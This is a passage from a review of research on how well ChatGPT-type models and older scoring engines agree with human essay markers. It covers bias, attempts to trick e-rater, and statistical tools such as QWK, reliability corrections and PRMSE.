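*Grading the Graders* (Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's marks with those of eight instructors on 186 essays from an introductory psychology course at West Point, the American military academy. The instructors had met beforehand to agree on how to apply the rubric. On a 100-point scale, GPT-3.5's marks were on average 3.6 points higher than the instructors'. GPT-4o's average was not significantly different from theirs, but its marks were more than 25 points higher on some essays and more than 25 points lower on others.

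The conclusion that agreement is low is based on a Bland–Altman plot, a method from medical research for deciding whether one measuring device can replace another. It plots the difference between each essay's two marks against their average. GPT-4o gave about four marks more than the instructors in the lowest quarter of essays and nearly five fewer in the highest quarter. This pattern appears whenever one set of marks has a smaller SD than the other, so it is another sign of compression. Comparing only the average marks would have made GPT-4o look better, because the extra marks for weak essays cancelled out the missing marks for strong ones.

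Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, give the most detailed picture of how far individual marks can be out. They took 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from a British university, choosing them to cover as wide a range of marks as possible. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, which the university combined into an overall mark out of 100. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked the essays on the same criteria in four different set-ups:

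| What the model received | GPT-4o's bias | GPT-5.1's bias |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric, with each essay on its own | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| The rubric, with all the essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Human marks as well | between +2 and +4 | between +2 and +4 |
| Human marks and written feedback as well | +5.2 | between +2 and +4 |

The human average was 66.1, and GPT-4o's bias of 1.2 marks in the first set-up was not statistically significant. Averages alone would therefore make it look like a good substitute for a human marker, but on individual essays the models' overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. For organisation, one of the seven criteria, the gaps ran from −37 to +40. Errors on different criteria partly cancel out, so much of this disagreement does not show in the overall mark. A student who used the marks for each criterion to decide what to work on would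 get poor advice even when the overall mark was about right.

The models' marks were at least fairly repeatable. When Kay and colleagues had each model mark 15 of the essays five times, an essay's overall mark typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 for GPT-4o and 2.0 for GPT-5.1. Repeatability therefore also differs between studies.

Kay and colleagues based their verdict on the gaps between chatbot and human marks for individual essays, and on a regression. They did not calculate a kappa, an MSE or a correlation between the two sets of marks. The regression estimates how much the chatbot's mark rises when the human mark rises by one point. Perfect agreement would give 1, but the estimate was 0.038. It predicts a chatbot mark of about 66 for an essay that the human marker gave 50, and about 67 for one given 80.

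They interpret this as compression by chatbots that can still broadly tell better essays from weaker ones, which is probably too generous. The slope of such a regression equals the correlation times the ratio of the chatbot's SD to the human SD. By the paper's estimates, the chatbots' marks had between 28% and 76% of the spread of the human marks on individual criteria, so a slope of 0.038 implies a correlation of at most about 0.14. This figure is rough because the slope and the spreads come from separate statistical models, but it suggests that the chatbots also ranked the essays poorly, in which case QWK would have been very low too.

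### Schoolchildren's short answers

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, statistically combined 890 QWKs that all came from the same ten questions. The questions belong to a companion to the ASAP essay collection. Schoolchildren answered them with short responses about science or a text they had read, most only a few dozen words long. The results come from fewer than ten studies, and many are for language models that researchers had trained on marked answers, so the analysis is only indirect evidence about chatbots marking essays.

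Agreement was lower on the reading questions than on the science ones, and lower for GPT-type models than for encoders, which are language models built to analyse text rather than write it. In the summary, Hardy gives the gap between the two types of model as 0.37, but on a transformed scale. If an encoder had a QWK of 0.75, that gap would put a GPT-type model at about 0.53, or 0.22 lower. In one version of the analysis, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, and Hardy warns readers to rely on the direction of the effects, not their size.

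More important for this view, models did no better on the questions where human markers agreed closely. One question asked children to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Two markers had a QWK of 0.97 with each other, while the best automated system reached 0.73 and GPT-4 reached 0.50, a gap too large for inconsistent human marking to explain. When Hardy tried the question on several models, they often failed to distinguish traits from actions or moods, such as "helping" or "frustrated".

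Hardy also thinks published results are too favourable. Of 75 studies that tested language models on this collection, 65 either left out QWK or did not report it for all ten questions. Hardy accuses researchers of hiding bad results. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as an interest only in science, but the questions they left out were often the ones that models perform worst on.

### Small samples, older models and narrow ranges

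Many of these studies are small, as supporters of chatbot marking can point out, so some of the variation that Li and colleagues found must be luck. With 60 essays, a chatbot whose true correlation with markers was 0.60 would usually show a correlation between 0.41 and 0.74. But luck alone is very unlikely to produce values as far apart as 0.05 and 0.91. Nor does it explain the low agreement in individual studies. The interval around Lundgren's kappa reaches only 0.33, and the interval around the correlation for the best of Gaggioli's five models reaches about 0.27.

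A better objection is that these studies used older models. Lundgren used GPT-4 and Wetzler's team used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and some later results are more encouraging. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) found a concordance correlation, which has the same formula as QWK, of 0.81 between GPT-5 and a human marker on questions from a school curriculum. *Reliability of ChatGPT-5.0 as an Automated Essay Scoring Tool* tested three prompt designs and two ways of giving the model the essays, and found moderate to substantial agreement with human marks.

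But newer models have not made agreement predictable. GPT-5.1 performed much like GPT-4o on the bioscience essays, and GPT-5 did worse than a smaller model on the Massachusetts state tests. Corsi and colleagues, who used models from 2026, concluded that nobody can choose the right model in advance. Published studies will also always lag behind the newest models. ChatGPT 5.5 was already the current version when Kay and colleagues submitted their paper. A university that relies on this reply would have to test each new model on its own students' work, which is close to what the critics recommend.

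A narrow range of marks lowers kappa, QWK and correlation, and this could have affected the Italian study, where the human marks had an SD of 2.17 on a scale of 30. But if a chatbot's errors stayed the same size, halving the spread of the human marks would only reduce a correlation of 0.60 to about 0.35, not to zero. A narrow range also does not explain the low agreement found by Kay and colleagues, who deliberately chose a wide range of essays, or by Lundgren, whose teachers used the seven-point scale fairly freely.

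The strongest objection to this view is that the human marks may be unreliable. None of the four university studies reports how well two markers agreed on the same essays. Lundgren admits that two teachers might have agreed no better with each other than GPT-4 did with the human marks. At the Italian university, two people assessed every essay, but there was no record of who gave which mark. Kay and colleagues had one academic's mark for each essay and suggest that future studies use a consensus mark. If human markers also agree poorly on such essays, a kappa of 0.18 is weaker evidence against chatbot marking than it looks.

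But unreliable human marks cannot explain why a chatbot's marks change. Between the first two set-ups in the bioscience study, GPT-5.1's average rose by 10.9 marks, more than the width of a British degree class. The essays, rubric and human marks were the same in both.

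## The view that agreement with markers is the wrong test

Supporters and critics of chatbot marking mostly argue about how closely a chatbot's marks match human ones, but others think this is the wrong test, because a chatbot can give the same mark as a teacher for different reasons. Suppose a teacher gives a history essay 65 because the argument is sound but leaves out some evidence. A chatbot might also give it 65, but because the sentences are fluent and the essay is slightly longer than average. Only the teacher's mark would then reflect how well the student understands history.

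Length alone can produce high agreement. Suppose the essays in a large set average 1,000 words with an SD of 200, and the human marks average 60 with an SD of 10. Suppose also that length and marks correlate at 0.7, because longer essays tend to be better. A program could start at 60, add a mark for every 20 words above 1,000 and subtract one for every 20 words below. Its QWK with the markers would be 0.70, the usual threshold for scoring engines. A student who repeated a 200-word passage would gain ten marks.

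An early version of e-rater, ETS's scoring engine, had a similar problem. *Beyond Essay Length* (2004) found that it explained little of the variation in human marks on TOEFL essays beyond what length predicted, though a later version did significantly better.

### Fooling the scoring engines

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) report the best-known test of this weakness in *Stumping E-Rater*. They explained to a group of writers how e-rater worked and invited them to trick it. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They wrote 63 essays for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, and two trained readers marked the essays on the same six-point scale as e-rater.

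The writers expected e-rater to overmark 30 of the essays, and it did so for 26. It gave eight of those at least two points too many. The most effective trick was repeating the same paragraphs over and over. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the essay had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The writers had less success getting marks that were too low, managing it with 10 of 24 essays.

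Tests on ordinary essays had not shown how serious this weakness was. The same researchers also tested e-rater on essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students, according to Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*. E-rater came within a point of a human reader 93% of the time, and two human readers came within a point of each other 99% of the time. On the trick essays, the figures were about 65% and 92%.

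ETS later added filters that send repetitive essays to human readers, but critics found other tricks. Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT, developed a program that produces incoherent essays full of the features that engines reward. Perelman reported in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that several engines gave these essays high marks. ETS researchers reported in 2018 that e-rater could now detect them.

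Perelman also objected to a 2012 study by Shermis and Ben Hamner, which concluded that commercial engines marked the ASAP essays about as well as people did. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman argues that the study never defined good writing, so nobody could judge whether the marks measured it. Four of the eight questions had rubrics that rewarded understanding of a text and ignored the quality of the writing. One asked about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the markers had a list of them. Perelman predicted with some confidence that a simple program could mark such answers well by counting key phrases. A reading test should reward points from the text, but a program that only counts phrases could not distinguish an explanation from a list.

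Chatbots are harder to fool in some ways. Tes' *Could ChatGPT mark your students' essays?* describes two tests in which Daisy Christodoulou swapped words in an essay. An early version of ChatGPT noticed when she turned an essay about banning cigarettes into one about banning mobile phones. But it gave top marks to a good essay on *Romeo and Juliet* that she had made nonsensical by replacing names from the play with ones from *Great Expectations*. Two essays are little evidence about how current models would do.

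### Language and content

One way to learn what a chatbot responds to is to compare its marks with teachers' marks on separate criteria. Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI grade your essays?*, did this with 20 stories by German pupils in Years 7 and 8. Thirty-seven teachers took part, and an average of about five marked each story on ten six-point scales. The models marked every story ten times without examples. These are the Spearman correlations between the average human and chatbot marks for GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering:

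| Criterion | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Language** | | |
| Spelling and punctuation | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Direct speech and inner monologue | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Vivid language | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Expression and sentence structure | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| **Content** | | |
| Conclusion | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Headline | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Plot logic | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Main part | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Introduction | 0.33 | 0.13 |
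| **Overall mark** | 0.58 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o's correlations with the teachers' marks average 0.67 for language and 0.38 for content, while o1's average 0.76 and 0.52. A school that looked only at o1's overall correlation of 0.74 would not know that o1's marks for introductions were almost unrelated to the teachers'. The model also marked plot logic 1.26 points higher than the teachers did, but spelling half a point lower.

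Seßler and colleagues then looked at which criteria were associated with a high overall mark. For teachers, the main part of the story and the logic of its plot mattered most. GPT-4o put more weight on spelling and vivid language, while o1 was closer to the teachers. This supports the worry that chatbots reward style over substance, which ai@cam (2026) also reports from the three-university study of psychology assignments.

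The correlations are imprecise, though, because there were only 20 stories. For the main part, o1's correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.75. The teachers' average marks also varied less for introductions (SD 0.79) than for spelling (SD 1.16), and less variation tends to lower a correlation.

### Comparing written reasons

Chatbots can also explain their marks, so researchers can compare their reasons with a marker's. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, used 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese. After seeing marked examples, seven models marked the emails from 0 to 6 and gave their reasons. The researchers converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar that list was to the one for a human marker's explanation.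 A similarity of 1 would mean the two lists pointed in the same direction.

Hua and colleagues concluded that the reasons were more alike when the marks matched, but their figures don't support this. Averaged over all the models' explanations, similarity was 0.49 when the marks were identical and 0.52 when they were one point apart. For six of the seven models, it was higher when the marks differed by a point. GPT-4o agreed best with this marker, with a QWK of 0.86, but the similarity of its reasons when the marks matched was only 0.45, compared with 0.60 for o1, which had a QWK of 0.66.

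This fits the argument that a chatbot can give the same mark as a human marker for different reasons, but the measure is crude. The researchers removed all Chinese characters before the comparison, which would have deleted any words the explanations quoted from students' emails. They also had reasons from only one human marker, so the study can't show how similar two markers' reasons would have been. And a chatbot's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the mark.

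### What No More Marking's AI judges respond to

The most favourable evidence on validity comes from No More Marking, a company that sells AI judging to schools. Its assessments use comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and chooses the better one. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written by the company's director of education and its chief executive, reports that two people choose the same piece about 85% of the time, and that the AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.70 and 0.65.

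They also offer evidence that does not depend on agreement. Children's writing normally improves quickly at first, then more slowly, and the AI judges' results for Australian pupils in Years 2 to 6 followed this pattern. Pupils' results also correlated from one assessment to the next about as strongly in schools with AI judges as in schools with human ones. Christodoulou reviewed the largest disagreements between people and the AI and found that most came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

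The growth curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because older children also write more. A program that counted words might produce a similar curve, and children who write a lot in one assessment probably do so in the next. Christodoulou and Wheadon use length as an example of something an AI could measure very consistently without measuring quality. Comparing the judges' choices on pairs of equal length would be a better check. Christodoulou and Wheadon also say they still need to test whether pupils can trick the AI, and whether teaching will change once schools know what it rewards. For now, people make 10% of the judgements, so that every piece of writing gets two human readings.

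### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct test is to change one feature of an essay and have the chatbot mark it again. Correcting the spelling should not affect a mark for historical knowledge, but removing the evidence should. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* used this method on older engines, with changes such as adding song lyrics or false statements. People lowered their marks by about three or four points out of ten on average. The engines lowered theirs by two at most, and raised them by one for some changes.

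Newer systems can do much better. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scorer that uses GPT-5 models to look for skills such as collaboration in students' answers about workplace and study dilemmas. A formula fitted to human marks then turns those features into a mark from 1 to 5. They altered 545 answers in several ways:

| Change to the answers | Average mark |
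|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Restate the scenario at the end | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Introduce errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Introduce errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 |

Repeating the answer lowered the average mark, whereas in an earlier study of an older type of language model, repetition added 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The spelling result is also impressive, since text with errors in 30% of its characters is barely legible. The stock sentence raised marks slightly, though it probably shouldn't have. But these answers averaged only 54 words, and the scorer had human-marked answers to learn from. Walsh and Ivan also work for Acuity Insights, which developed the scorer.

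Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, found the opposite when two models marked 180 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. Jadhav added grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing while keeping the content the same. The prompt told the models not to penalise style, but all three changes lowered both models' essay marks, by 0.64 to 4.25 SDs. The largest fall may not be a huge loss of marks, because the SD is small when marks are bunched together. If the SD were 0.3 points, for example, a fall of 4.25 SDs would be about 1.3 points.

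The results may differ because Walsh and Ivan's scorer looked for particular skills, while Jadhav relied on an instruction to ignore style. Many teachers would take marks off for grammatical errors, so the fall in marks is a fault only because Jadhav's prompt had ruled it out. Anyone who runs such a test must first decide what the mark should measure, and Perelman accused Shermis and Hamner of failing to do so.

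### Errors that affect some students more than others

Another check is whether a chatbot's errors favour particular groups of students. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 3 model on 480 essays and tested it on the whole TOEFL11 collection. The model gave 78% of the essays the same band as the human markers did, with a QWK of 0.70. But within each band, it gave higher marks to writers from European-language backgrounds than to those from East Asian ones.

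The comparison has to be within bands because the groups' human marks differ. For instance, 61% of German speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers'. Even so, some of the gap within bands could reflect real differences. The medium band covers original marks from 2.5 to 3.5, and German speakers' medium essays may more often have been near the top of it. The public collection gives only the bands, so nobody can use it to check this.

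ETS had the full human marks when it found a similar problem with e-rater. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater gave test-takers from mainland China marks more than half an SD higher than human readers did, though the human and e-rater averages were almost identical for most other groups. E-rater seemed to be too lenient on grammar and to overvalue long essays. ETS decided to use e-rater only to check a human reader's mark, and to call in a second reader when the two disagreed.

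Researchers can also compare how often each group gets the marks it deserves. Under a standard called equalised odds, the chance of getting a high mark should be the same in every group among essays that deserve one, and also among essays that don't. Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, used this approach and found that both GPT-4o mini and older kinds of scoring engine had problems with bias.

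*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by Warr that gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing with different details about the student's race, family income and school. The scores changed with the description, and differences in writing quality can't explain this because the writing was the same. A teacher can avoid this particular problem by leaving such details out, but the phrasing of an essay may still suggest a student's background.

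Agreement with human marks cannot reveal a bias that markers and chatbots share. Suppose markers give a fifth of the students five marks too few because of how those students phrase their essays. One chatbot does the same and another marks everyone fairly, and both make random errors with an SD of 6. Measured against the human marks, the unfair chatbot has an MSE of 36 and the fair one has an MSE of 41, so a university that chose by MSE would pick the unfair one. Comparing errors across groups would also mislead the university, because the fair chatbot would appear to favour the students the markers had marked down. Giving a chatbot those human marks as examples, or fine-tuning it on them, could teach it the same bias.

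### Human markers are hard to inspect too

Defenders of agreement can reply that length and style also influence human marks. Otherwise the word-counting program could not have agreed with markers. No More Marking used another AI to check the factual claims in a sample of pupils' essays on the Battle of Hastings. The company's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* reports that essays with more false statements got better marks on average. Teachers and the AI judges both preferred an ambitious essay that gave the wrong month for the battle to a very short one without errors. The company argues that they were right, because pupils who attempt more make more mistakes, and that a quiz is a better test of facts. If so, a chatbot that overlooks a few errors may be marking as a good teacher would.

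Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, calls language models "black boxes" in its *Principles of AI use in marking* because even experts struggle to explain their outputs. But ETS points out that researchers know little about what goes on in a human marker's mind either. ETS adds that this could undermine confidence in programs that imitate human marks, so the comparison with human markers does not fully defend agreement as a test. Chatbots are easier to experiment on than human markers, because they can mark hundreds of altered copies of an essay without remembering the earlier ones.

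The strongest reply is that there is little else to compare the marks with. Powers and colleagues tried comparing marks for GRE essays with marks for the same students' coursework. One human reader's marks correlated with the coursework marks at 0.31, and e-rater's at 0.24. The correlation was 0.38 for two readers together and 0.33 for one reader plus e-rater. This suggests that e-rater's marks reflected the students' writing ability somewhat less well than a reader's did, but all the correlations are low. Trained human raters also marked the coursework, so even this test relied on human judgement.

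### What agreement can rule out

If the human marks are reliable and a chatbot's marks hardly correlate with them, the chatbot is not measuring what the markers measure. Good agreement can also rule out some shortcuts, if it is higher than the shortcut alone would produce. If a chatbot's marks and the human marks each correlated at 0.7 with essay length and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A correlation of 0.5 between them could therefore be due almost entirely to length.

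If the chatbot's marks and the human marks each have a correlation of 0.7 with essay length, length alone could produce a correlation of 0.49 between them, but not 0.8. Removing the part that length predicts leaves a correlation of (0.8 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.61, so the chatbot and the markers would still largely agree about essays of the same length. Researchers can do the same calculation for spelling, vocabulary or anything else they can measure. The calculation cannot rule out a shortcut that nobody has thought to measure, or show how the chatbot would mark an essay that a student had padded on purpose.

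## How much agreement the markers' own errors allow

When a chatbot gives an essay 58 and a marker gives it 68, the marker may be wrong. Supporters of chatbot marking attribute low agreement to such errors, while critics reply that human error cannot explain all of it. Settling this requires knowing how reliable the human marks are, which few studies of university essays have measured. But older research shows how well markers usually agree, and researchers can calculate how much agreement a given amount of human error allows.

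### How well markers agree with each other

Corsi and colleagues had only one human mark per assignment, so they took their benchmark from two studies of British universities. Laming (1990) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 between pairs of markers who marked exam answers without seeing each other's marks. Dracup (1997) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 on the compulsory units of a psychology degree, and lower ones on optional units. The highest rank correlation between a single chatbot and the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, well within both ranges. It was 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan, just below both. But the ranges are so wide that a chatbot could fall within them and still agree with a human marker much less than another human would.

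Agreement depends heavily on the type of question. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2009) reports that examiners generally agree more on structured questions than on essays, and more when the mark scheme leaves less to judgement. The GCSE answers in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* fit this pattern. The QWK between two examiners was 0.84 in maths but only 0.65 in English.

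The lowest figures come from Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Five experienced markers at Durham University marked 60 scripts, each containing five short essays on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, so one marker's ranking was almost no use for predicting another's. Their marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.84 points out of 100.

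Yeadon and colleagues say that such low reliability is not unusual for short essays with one overall mark, but it is far below the other figures here. It may be low because the scripts were very similar in quality. Markers who are typically five or six marks out can rank essays fairly well if the essays are 20 marks apart, but not if they are two marks apart.

### True scores and errors

Classical test theory, the standard way to analyse unreliable marks, treats each mark as the sum of two parts:

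mark = true score + error

The error is the difference between this mark and the true score (the average from a very large pool of markers). It can come from tiredness, a misread paragraph or a dislike of the argument. The theory assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to one another.

Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the marks. Suppose one marker's marks have a variance of 100 (an SD of 10), of which 60 comes from differences in true score and 40 from error. The reliability is then 0.60. Two such markers would also correlate at 0.60, because the true score is all that their marks have in common. Researchers can therefore estimate reliability, which they cannot observe directly, from the correlation between two markers.

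Averaging the two marks halves the error variance to 20 and leaves the true-score variance at 60, so the reliability of the average is 60 / 80 = 0.75. For an average of n markers who each have reliability ρ, the general formula is:

reliability of the average = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Real markers roughly fit the formula. The *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes an experiment from the 1960s in which four biology teachers marked essay answers from 290 scripts. Two teachers' marks correlated at 0.64 on average. Averages of two teachers' marks correlated with each other at 0.84, compared with the 0.78 that the formula gives. The higher figure may have arisen because some of the pairs had a teacher in common.

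If markers disagree a lot, even the average of several marks can be fairly unreliable. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked Korean essays written by students and by language models. For organisation, reliability was 0.62 for one reader and 0.83 for the average of three. For content, the average of three reached only 0.62, which implies about 0.36 for a single reader.

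### The most a chatbot could reach

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses this model to derive two limits on QWK. The first is for a perfect chatbot, whose marks match the true scores exactly. It would still disagree with the human marks because they contain error. In the example, the covariance between the true scores and the average of two markers' marks is 60, so the correlation is 60 / √(60 × 80) = 0.87, which is the square root of the human marks' reliability, √0.75.

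The second limit applies to a chatbot whose errors are as large as a single marker's. Its marks have a reliability of 0.60, so their correlation with the average of two markers is √(0.60 × 0.75) = 0.67. For both limits, the correlation equals the QWK if the chatbot's marks have the same mean and spread as the human ones.

The limits depend on how many markers contributed to the human mark:

| Human mark | Reliability | Correlation of a perfect chatbot | Correlation of a chatbot as error-prone as one marker | RMSE of true scores |
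|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 6.3 |
| Average of two | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 4.5 |
| Average of five | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 2.8 |

The last column shows that error in the human marks also sets a minimum for MSE. A chatbot that gave every essay its true score would still have an RMSE of 6.3 marks against a single marker.

Many studies test whether a chatbot agrees with the average of two markers as closely as the markers agree with each other. Uto shows that this test is too easy. In the example, a chatbot would pass with a correlation of 0.60, but a third marker would be expected to reach 0.67.

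Uto checked the first limit by simulating 1,000 essays marked from 0 to 10 by two markers, whose errors ranged from small to large. When the errors had an SD of one point, the QWK between the true scores and the average of the two markers was 0.96, and the formula gave 0.97. When the SD was three points, this QWK was 0.80 and the formula gave 0.81, although the two markers' QWK with each other was only 0.48. The simulation did not include a chatbot with errors like a marker's, so it did not test the second limit directly. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) provides a check from speech, using 80 people's ratings of second-language speakers. For fluency, the formula gave a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the whole panel, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

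Uto then calculated both limits for ASAP and for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English with separate marks for six traits. These are average QWKs:

| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| The two markers with each other | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Limit for a system as error-prone as one marker | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Limit for a perfect system | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| BERT-based scoring engine | 0.75 | 0.54 |
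| Stronger scoring engine | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The engines are not chatbots, and the results for the stronger ones come from slightly different set-ups. On ELLIPSE, even the BERT engine agreed with the human marks better than the markers agreed with each other, but it did not reach the level of a third marker. In The Learning Agency's test, GPT-4 averaged 0.72 on ASAP, which is below the markers' own agreement and further below 0.80.

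The same algebra explains how a chatbot can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other, as happened with the GCSE answers. In English, GPT-5.5's QWK with the examiners averaged 0.75, while the examiners' QWK with each other was 0.65. If 0.65 is the reliability of one examiner, a perfect chatbot would have a QWK of √0.65 = 0.81 with each of them. GPT-5.5 came close to that, which is among the best evidence for the view that chatbots mark as well as people.

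The evidence is still limited. The English results come from eight questions in mock exams by Medly AI, the company whose staff ran the study. The two examiners may also not be typical of examiners in general, a limitation noted in the study. If one marked more severely than the other, their QWK would be lower than their correlation. A chatbot of intermediate severity could then agree with both examiners better than they agreed with each other, without ranking the essays any better.

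### Correcting a correlation for unreliable marks

Researchers can also work backwards, from a chatbot's correlation with the human marks to its correlation with the true scores:

correlation with true scores = observed correlation / √(reliability of the human marks)

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares AI judges with workers' own ratings of AI output, traces the idea of correcting a correlation for unreliable marks to Charles Spearman in 1904. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the marks' reliability. If a chatbot correlates with the human marks at 0.45 and their reliability is 0.60, the corrected figure is 0.45 / 0.77 = 0.58. If their reliability is 0.90, it is only 0.47. A worse chatbot could therefore show the same observed correlation as a mediocre one if it were compared with more reliable human marks.

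GPT-4's highest correlation with the teachers' marks on Lundgren's political science essays was 0.43. If those marks were as reliable as the exam marks in Laming's study, correcting for their errors would raise the correlation to between 0.51 and 0.63. Human error could therefore explain part of the low agreement, but could fully explain it only if the marks' reliability were 0.43², or 0.18, far below Laming's range.

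The correction doesn't help the chatbots that marked the Italian psychology essays, because their correlations were almost exactly zero and stay near zero after it is applied. Human error could explain that result only if the human marks were almost completely unreliable. Yeadon and colleagues found marks that unreliable on the Durham scripts, where single-marker reliability was 0.035. At that reliability, even a perfect chatbot would correlate with one marker at only 0.19.

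Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark 55 of those scripts and compared their marks with the average of the five human markers' marks. The rank correlations ran from −0.10 to 0.15. By the formula, the average of five such markers has a reliability of about 0.15, so a perfect chatbot's marks would have a correlation of about 0.39 with that average, and another human marker's about 0.07. The models' low correlations therefore don't show that they were worse than a human marker, because there were too few scripts, and the human marks were too unreliable, to tell a good marker from a bad one.

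MAE was misleadingly low on the same scripts. When the models received marked examples, the average of their marks had an MAE of only 3.2 marks against the human average, less than half the typical gap between two markers. But its rank correlation was still only 0.03. Yeadon and colleagues concluded that the models had learned where marks usually fall, not which essays were better. Giving every script the average mark would have produced an even lower MAE, about 2.3 marks, judging by the published spread and reliability.

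The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of reliability. If that estimate is too low, the corrected correlation overstates the chatbot's agreement with human markers. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with short psychological scales. In small samples, a corrected correlation can even exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

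### PRMSE

Correlation ignores severity and spread, so a corrected correlation ignores them too. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) applies the same kind of correction to MSE. Where S is the chatbot's mark, T is the true score and E means the average over all essays, it is:

PRMSE = 1 − E[(S − T)²] / var(T)

This is R² calculated with true scores instead of human marks. It is 1 if the chatbot's marks equal the true scores, 0 if the chatbot gives every essay the average true score, and negative if its mean squared error is larger than it would be if it gave every essay that average.

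Nobody knows any essay's true score, but the average squared error can still be estimated if two people have marked some of the essays. Their marks for the same essay differ only because of their errors, so one marker's error variance is half the average squared difference between the two marks. In the running example, the average squared difference is 80, so the error variance is 40.

Suppose a chatbot has an MSE of 50 against the average of the two markers' marks. That average has an error variance of 20, so the chatbot's MSE against the true scores is 50 − 20 = 30. The variance of the true scores is 80 − 20 = 60, so PRMSE is 1 − 30/60 = 0.50. The ordinary R² would be 1 − 50/80 = 0.38 against the average of two markers and 0.30 against one marker, but PRMSE would be 0.50 in both cases. Without double marking, nobody could tell how much of the variance of 100 in a single marker's marks was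 error.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested how well this works. They simulated 10,000 essays with known true scores, 200 markers of varying quality and 25 scoring systems. One system had an R² of 0.80 with the true scores. They compared its marks with the averages of many pairs of markers, from pairs who correlated at about 0.40 to pairs who correlated at about 0.80:

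| Statistic for the same set of system marks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r (average for the worst and best markers) | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| R² | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| PRMSE | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The correlations of 0.69 and 0.86 here belong to a single set of marks, though a reader who found them in two separate studies would naturally think the second system was better. Another common way to allow for human error is to subtract the system's agreement from the markers' agreement with each other. When Loukina and colleagues assigned different markers to different systems, this method ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones, while PRMSE put the groups of systems in the right order.

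The drawback of PRMSE is that it needs many double-marked essays. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the markers correlate above 0.65. The essays must be a random sample, and the number needed does not depend on the size of the collection. With only 100 double-marked essays and markers who correlated at 0.65, estimates of one system's PRMSE spanned a range of 0.26.

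That calls for caution about the Massachusetts results, where Tian and colleagues had at most 128 English answers per model. If they estimated the markers' errors from those answers alone, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 (0.94) and Haiku 4.5 (0.83) in reading comprehension could easily be due to chance. The gap between either model and GPT-5 Mini (0.30) is too large for that. A single university course will rarely have even 500 essays, so PRMSE suits exam boards better than individual departments.

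### Errors that markers share

All these calculations assume that markers' errors are independent. If the second marker sees the first one's mark before deciding, the two will agree more closely than if they had judged separately, and reliability will look higher than it is. Blind double marking, as in Laming's study, avoids this.

Adding more markers does not remove a preference that all of them share. Suppose every marker favours long essays, whatever their quality, and this accounts for 15 of the 60 units of true-score variance in the example. The true score is the average mark from a large pool of markers, so it includes the preference. A chatbot that measured only quality, without error, would correlate with a single marker at 0.67 instead of 0.77. Its correlation with the average of even an unlimited number of markers could not exceed 0.87.

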